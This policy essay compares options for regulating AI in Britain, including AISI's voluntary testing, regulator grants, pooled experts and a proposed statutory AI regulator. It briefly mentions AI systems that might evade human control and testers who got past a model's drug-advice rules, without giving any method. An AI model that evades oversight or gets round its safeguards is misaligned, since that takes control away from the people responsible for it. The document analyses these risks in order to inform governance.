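AISI has much more direct influence at the top of government than in any ward or town hall. On 30 November it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), and Burnham read from it to a committee of MPs the same day. The directors believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

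Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AI companies to work with AISI on new standards. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

The directors wrote about the most advanced systems, but their doubts about safety techniques also matter for ordinary decisions. A hospital that shares those doubts should rely less on the refusals the developer trained into the prescribing agent's model and more on safeguards outside the model. The hospital's managers would have to reach that conclusion themselves, since neither the letter nor the announcements that followed were meant for them.

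### Dependence, secrecy and everyday harms

AISI can test early only while companies find its visits useful, so critics can reasonably ask whether it would publish findings that embarrassed them. METR's researchers admitted to a milder form of this pressure after their investigation at OpenAI. AISI has some protection that METR lacks, because taxpayers fund it and ministers can raise a dispute with the company or with Washington, as Narayan did. Developers' own documents list flaws that AISI found, which is fairly good evidence that it searches hard for them. But developers choose what goes into those documents, and nobody outside can tell what they left out.

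Secrecy causes a more practical problem for regulators. If AISI told the MHRA in confidence that a model's safeguards were poor, the MHRA would struggle to refuse a device on those grounds, because the manufacturer could challenge the decision in court and ask to see the evidence. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the wording of a working jailbreak, but AISI could still give a regulator a short finding that it may cite. The finding could state, for example, that testers got past a model's rules on drug advice in under an hour, without describing the method.

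AISI's critics object most strongly to what it leaves out. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, attacked AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that AI systems themselves create serious risks in national security work. The equality regulator, the EHRC, has the least money of the British bodies that gave evidence to Parliament, and AISI, the only unit that could lend it technical staff, has been told to concentrate on other issues.

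I think AISI's narrow focus is easier to defend than it looks. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a weapon requires rare skills, security clearance and the developer's cooperation, while testing whether a recruitment agent treats applicants fairly requires matched applications, a statistician and somebody who knows about hiring. Moving AISI's specialists from the weapons tests to the hiring tests would be a poor use of their skills. But somebody still has to do the hiring tests. In August 2026 the Royal Statistical Society told the AI minister that Britain's regulatory framework had developed faster than the evaluation skills and methods needed to support it, and asked for more statistical expertise across the regulators.

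Cavanaugh and Camilleri would widen AISI's remit. They want it to help assurance companies become trusted providers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and develop Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, into a common standard. Several other countries' institutes already use Inspect, as do independent evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that these changes would take AISI beyond security research and need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, and would not have it fund research or run AI projects for the public sector.

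Rough arithmetic suggests that AISI could support regulators more easily than local bodies. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI. If each asked AISI for ten days of a specialist's time a month, that would be 130 days, or between six and seven full-time staff, which AISI could probably spare. England alone has more than 300 councils, and one day a month for each would take another 15 people to answer questions about routine tools such as chatbots and parking cameras. Supporting hospitals would take many more.

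AISI already seems slow to answer outside requests. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. The delay could be due to poor administration rather than a shortage of staff, but a district council would have even less hope of a quick reply.

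The government has so far resisted giving AISI regulatory powers. When asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding functions, a minister restated the policy of relying on existing regulators (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). If Britain did create a statutory AI regulator, there is a case for keeping the testers separate from it, because companies may show less to a body that can fine them. The EU will soon have evidence on whether they do.

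In the meantime, AISI could help hospitals and councils without visiting them or seeing unreleased models. Its staff could work with the MHRA and a few pharmacists to write a test for allergy errors, run it on Inspect, and publish the software with instructions for marking the answers. A hospital would supply its own past cases and keep the records on its own computers. The hospital could rerun the test whenever the model changed, even if the US government had told developers to withhold new models from the UK.

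## Would pooled staff, training or a single AI regulator work better?

AISI concentrates on dangerous AI abilities such as hacking, so regulators that need help assessing hiring tools or medical chatbots must look elsewhere. Britain has tried paying regulators to build their own expertise and getting them to work together. Two parliamentary committees now want a new AI regulator as well.

### What Britain's grants paid for

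In February 2024 the government promised £10 million to improve regulators' AI expertise and help them "to identify and understand risks in their domain", according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise*. The government admitted that some regulators were less prepared than others, and said the money could be spent on research and practical tools. Officials were to work out the details with the regulators over the following months.

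The government does not seem to have published an account of how it spent the £10 million. The ministers who promised it lost office in a general election five months later. The sum was small. Shared equally among the 13 or more regulators whose work touches on AI, it would come to about £770,000 each, enough to employ one specialist for about five years if the post costs £150,000 a year, including overheads.

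A smaller fund with a different purpose followed in September 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced £2.7 million for regulators to try out AI. Greenberg's *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption* lists the energy regulator Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation among the recipients. Their projects include analysing accident reports with AI and running pilots in nuclear waste management. Kyle wanted faster approvals without lower safety standards. So the fund mainly pays regulators to use AI, and does little to help them assess other people's AI. It is unclear whether the £2.7 million came out of the original £10 million.

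Officials learn something about assessing AI by using it. An aviation inspector who has watched a model miss the cause of an accident will ask an airline better questions about a similar tool. But this is an indirect way to learn assessment, and nobody seems to have measured whether it works.

Training in assessment could take little staff time. If a regulator spent five days teaching each of 40 inspectors to read a vendor's test report, the course would take 200 working days, a little less than one person's year. The inspectors would learn to ask which version the vendor tested and whether it pooled results that should be separate. Such a course could bring results quickly, since New York's State Comptroller found 17 potential violations where the city's agency had found one, partly through checks that needed patience more than engineering. But it would not give inspectors access to a model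 or the power to refuse one, and some would leave for better-paid jobs soon after.

### Sharing people and methods

Pooling makes sense when regulators need a specialist only occasionally. A regulator that needs a statistician for 20 days a year can't justify hiring one, but 11 such regulators could share a full-time post.

Britain's main arrangement for cooperation between regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in July 2020. Its members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority, and each keeps its own staff and powers. In April 2024 the forum launched a pilot AI and Digital Hub, where companies could ask questions that crossed the members' remits. It later received £800,000 to develop an online library of digital rules (DRCF, 2025). This money was announced in the same speech as Kyle's fund and was apparently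 part of it. Both projects help companies understand regulation but don't give regulators anyone who can test AI models.

The forum also leaves out some of the bodies that most need help. Neither the EHRC nor the medicines regulator, the MHRA, is a member, although Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC had joined the forum for a one-off project on fairness in AI.

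Early on, a House of Lords committee called the forum "a small step" and worried that it had no robust way to settle conflicts between regulators, according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The committee recommended an independent chair to settle them. Its report, *Digital regulation*, also asked for a joint committee of Parliament to scrutinise the whole field, since no select committee had that job.

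Regulators can conflict over ordinary matters. A company that wants to check its recruitment agent for racial bias needs to know applicants' ethnicity. The EHRC has good reason to want companies to collect this data, but the ICO's rules treat it as especially sensitive. The forum can help two regulators agree on an answer, but it can't impose one.

In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute made a more ambitious proposal, an "AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub" based at a politically independent institution. The government's Office for AI commissioned the study behind the proposal, and a working group of regulators convened by the ICO advised on it. The hub would train regulators' staff, build shared tools, and help regulators share specialists and equipment. It would also map risks and look for gaps in regulation. Regulators would join voluntarily, with strong incentives to take part, and small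 ones would get the same access as large ones.

The government does not appear to have set up the hub. Its white paper of March 2023 put central coordination inside government instead. That work was supposed to include looking for gaps, but by February 2026 the AI minister had not seen a gap analysis.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier adviser, had a similar fate. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, concluded that a new AI regulator would inevitably overlap with existing ones, but doubted that those regulators could cope without central guidance. According to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*, the committee wanted the centre to find gaps in regulation and advise regulators, with a basis in law to protect its independence. In February 2024 the government renamed the centre the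 Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which remained part of a government department and worked on helping organisations adopt AI. Because the centre had no basis in law, ministers could change its purpose whenever they chose.

The EU already pools experts in data protection. The European Data Protection Board, where national data protection authorities meet, created a Support Pool of Experts under its strategy for 2021 to 2023. Outside specialists apply to join a list, and the board hires them for particular projects or to help an authority. Experts from the pool have written a checklist for auditing AI systems and a guide to privacy risks in large language models. A small authority can use both without hiring the people who wrote them.

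The pool adds skills but no powers, and someone at the authority still has to recognise that a case needs an outside expert. A published checklist shows only that the experts did some work. To find out whether their advice improved any decisions, someone would have to compare cases handled with and without it.

Shared methods would help beyond Europe too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries from public information and finds that most have relatively well-prepared institutions but are weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The assessment can't show how well any institution works, but it suggests that governments find it easier to create a body than to give it the ability to test AI systems. The report recommends making evaluation tools and standard methods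 available to more countries.

### The regulator the committee wants

Some existing regulators already cover the whole economy, such as the ICO for personal data. Florian Ostmann of the Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee that he therefore saw the choice as one between existing regulators and something new, rather than between sector and cross-sector regulation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights favoured a new body in September 2026. Months earlier, one of its members, Baroness Chakrabarti, had said it was receiving a lot of evidence in favour of an AI-specific body.

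The committee's report makes 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee wants an AI bill that would sort systems by risk and put few duties on low-risk ones, such as tools for shopping or planning a party. The law would set out broad principles, and codes of practice would contain the detail so that officials could update it more quickly.

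The new regulator would be independent and have its powers set out in law. People worried about an AI system would contact it first. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists investigations, a public record of incidents, and mandatory codes of practice with penalties among its functions. The regulator could also order a remedy for someone harmed by an AI system, without that person needing an expensive court case.

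The regulator's strongest powers would apply before a system goes into use. It could test AI systems, and no one could supply or deploy a system that poses a high risk to human rights without prior approval. If it found an unacceptable risk, it could block the launch or order the system off the market. Today the EHRC would have to hear about the recruitment agent that asks applicants with foreign names for extra references before it could investigate. Under the committee's plan, the vendor would probably have to show how the agent treats different groups before any employer could use it.

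Prior approval takes a lot of work. Suppose companies submit 1,000 high-risk systems a year, and each takes 15 working days to assess. At 220 working days per person, that would occupy about 68 assessors. If every system also changes its underlying model twice a year and needs a fresh assessment each time, the regulator would need about 200. It could reduce that number with change plans like the FDA's, but somebody would have to check those plans too.

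The committee also wants the law to establish AISI and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI for testing. This would replace the voluntary agreements AISI now depends on. AISI would study the models, and the new regulator would decide what companies may do with AI systems.

The division would be hardest to maintain for the most powerful systems. Rijo quotes the committee's recommendation to prohibit very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including those that could evade human control. To enforce this, someone must decide whether a system that has not escaped control could do so. AISI's directors say they are highly uncertain how far current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, so the regulator would have to rely on disputed evidence to enforce its most important ban.

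The committee says that many regulators now tackle some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. Mondaq reports that the new regulator could look for patterns across incidents and coordinate responses between sectors, which implies that the existing regulators would keep their roles. Their remits would still overlap with the new regulator's. A prescribing agent, for example, is probably a medical device and could also pose a high risk to patients' rights, so it might need approval from both the MHRA and the new regulator. Parliament would have to decide which approval came first and what happened if the two regulators disagreed.

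In November another committee, made up only of MPs, proposed a different kind of regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concentrates on the most advanced models and lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require developers to have their safety claims independently verified, pause risky training and delay a launch. The power to pause training would seldom matter because, as the MPs acknowledge, most leading developers are based in the United States and China, but a power over deployment in Britain would be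 easier to use against them.

### What ministers have said

The government has been moving away from legislation. In the July 2024 King's Speech, it promised to seek a law for developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 it agreed with a committee of MPs that AI-specific legislation was needed and said it would consult on proposals shortly, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The deadline for its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights passed in November without any commitments.

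Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, came closest to an answer in early December, when he said on television that passing a law in Britain would not make the risks go away, because the most advanced AI is developed in the United States and then China. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that he also opposed making developers submit to independent testing, in case Britain lost access to their models. He preferred preparedness, work with partners and a stronger British AI industry. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

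Reynolds's argument is reasonable for frontier models. Developers launched new models in September without AISI's usual tests, and the US government influenced that decision. But his argument does little to justify leaving ordinary products alone. A regulator could stop British employers from buying an AI recruitment agent without needing the cooperation of the company that trained the model, much as the MHRA can refuse a medical device. The model's developer would lose a few sales, so it would have little reason to leave the country.

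Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said that because the field is moving so fast, waiting would cause the government to notice growing risks too late and would not help it build the capacity to deal with them (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

### A new agency in the United States

In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart asked Congress to create a public agency. They doubt that an industry-run body could work without one behind it. They also argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technologies. The term adapts "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder.

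Ramzanali and Lenhart's best example is privacy. The Privacy Act of 1974 covered only federal agencies. Congress then legislated one sector or scandal at a time. In 1988, for instance, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. The Federal Trade Commission filled some of the gaps with its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Sector laws left most of the new market in personal data uncovered, and they expect the same to happen with AI if lawmakers write rules only for a few developers.

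Their agency would require safety testing and transparency. It would also deal with competition and data protection, because companies reach customers through search engines, app stores and cloud services. Its remit would be much wider than that of either British proposal. This would fit the way companies operate, but Congress would have to settle old arguments about privacy and market power at the same time as new ones about AI.

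### The case against starting again

Ludlam and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Brabners, doubt that one body could understand AI in every industry. They warn of one-size-fits-all rules and say the body would need to work closely with existing regulators. For instance, it would have to ask others how many people with diabetes go without eye examinations before it could judge the error rate of software like LumineticsCore.

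Building a new body also takes years. The regime for critical suppliers to finance took three years to go from legislation to its first designations, even though it relied on established regulators that already had staff. If Parliament passed an AI bill in 2027, a new regulator on the same timetable would make its first decisions in 2030. AISI could probably get legal powers sooner, since it already exists.

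A new regulator would also compete for the same people. If it hired 50 testers and half came from AISI and Ofcom, those two bodies would lose about a sixth of their combined 160 or so specialists. The other 25 would be a gain, especially if the new regulator paid as well as AISI does, but the net increase in experts would be only half the number it hired.

Regulators seem lukewarm about a single AI regulator, though they have an interest in keeping their remits. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they warned legal powers alone cannot deal with AI's harms, and said they need more money and closer cooperation. Politicians are divided. Lord Harper, a Conservative minister when the government chose its sector-based approach, told the Lords in June that he still opposed a single regulator and wanted existing ones to apply common principles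 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

A compromise would be the coordinating body that Breeze described, which would refer matters within Ofcom's expertise back to Ofcom. He added that products that cross regulatory boundaries, such as companion and therapy chatbots, would need more thought. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, which the MHRA regulates. Ofcom can act if a chatbot's users share content with one another. If a chatbot only offers lonely people company, but some of them treat it as a therapist, no regulator may be responsible for it. A small coordinating office with the legal authority to assign such cases could decide which regulator should take them, without testing the chatbots itself.

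Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposed a stronger version of this, a national AI centre with its own regulatory authority that would bring the sector regulators together. Either version could also run a single complaints service, which would help prevent misdirected complaints like those in New York.

### The remedies side by side

Each remedy supplies some of the five things a body needs better than others.

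| Remedy | Staff | Money | Access to the model | Legal powers | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and training | Better use of existing staff, few new ones | Small, one-off sums | None | None | Some, if the money goes to assessment |
| Cooperation forum | Advice from colleagues at other regulators | Little, mostly for projects | None | None beyond its members' own | Joint guidance, mainly for companies |
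| Shared hub or pool of experts | Specialists whom small regulators could not hire | Less duplicate spending | Only what a regulator or developer provides | None | Shared tests, checklists and training |
| Central testing unit | Rare skills in testing advanced models | Large, for one unit | Early but voluntary in Britain | None in Britain, strong in the EU | Good for hacking and weapons, poor for bias or wrong doses |
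| Single regulator | Must recruit its own | Needs a large new budget | Compulsory, through AISI | Strong, including approval and withdrawal | Must write or borrow them |

Only a single AI regulator, or a central unit with the EU's powers, could force a developer to cooperate. Grants, forums and pooled staff mostly help regulators use powers they already have. The EHRC can demand data from an employer whose hiring tool looks discriminatory, so a shared statistician would let it start work within months. Ofcom has specialists but no authority over the companies that train AI models, so neither a grant nor pooled staff would help it much with those companies.

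The remedies also depend on one another. A new regulator that assessed recruitment agents would need the same matched applications and pass marks as a pool of experts serving the EHRC. If the government paid to develop them now, a later regulator could take them over, and the EHRC could still use the test if Parliament never passed the bill.

Parliament could also grant legal powers without waiting for a new institution. It could give AISI a right to test models, or let the MHRA demand information from the company whose model runs inside a medical device. Small bills like these would leave products such as companion chatbots in the gaps between regulators' remits, and would add to the patchwork that Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise. But they would give powers to regulators that already know their sectors, probably some years before a new body could open.
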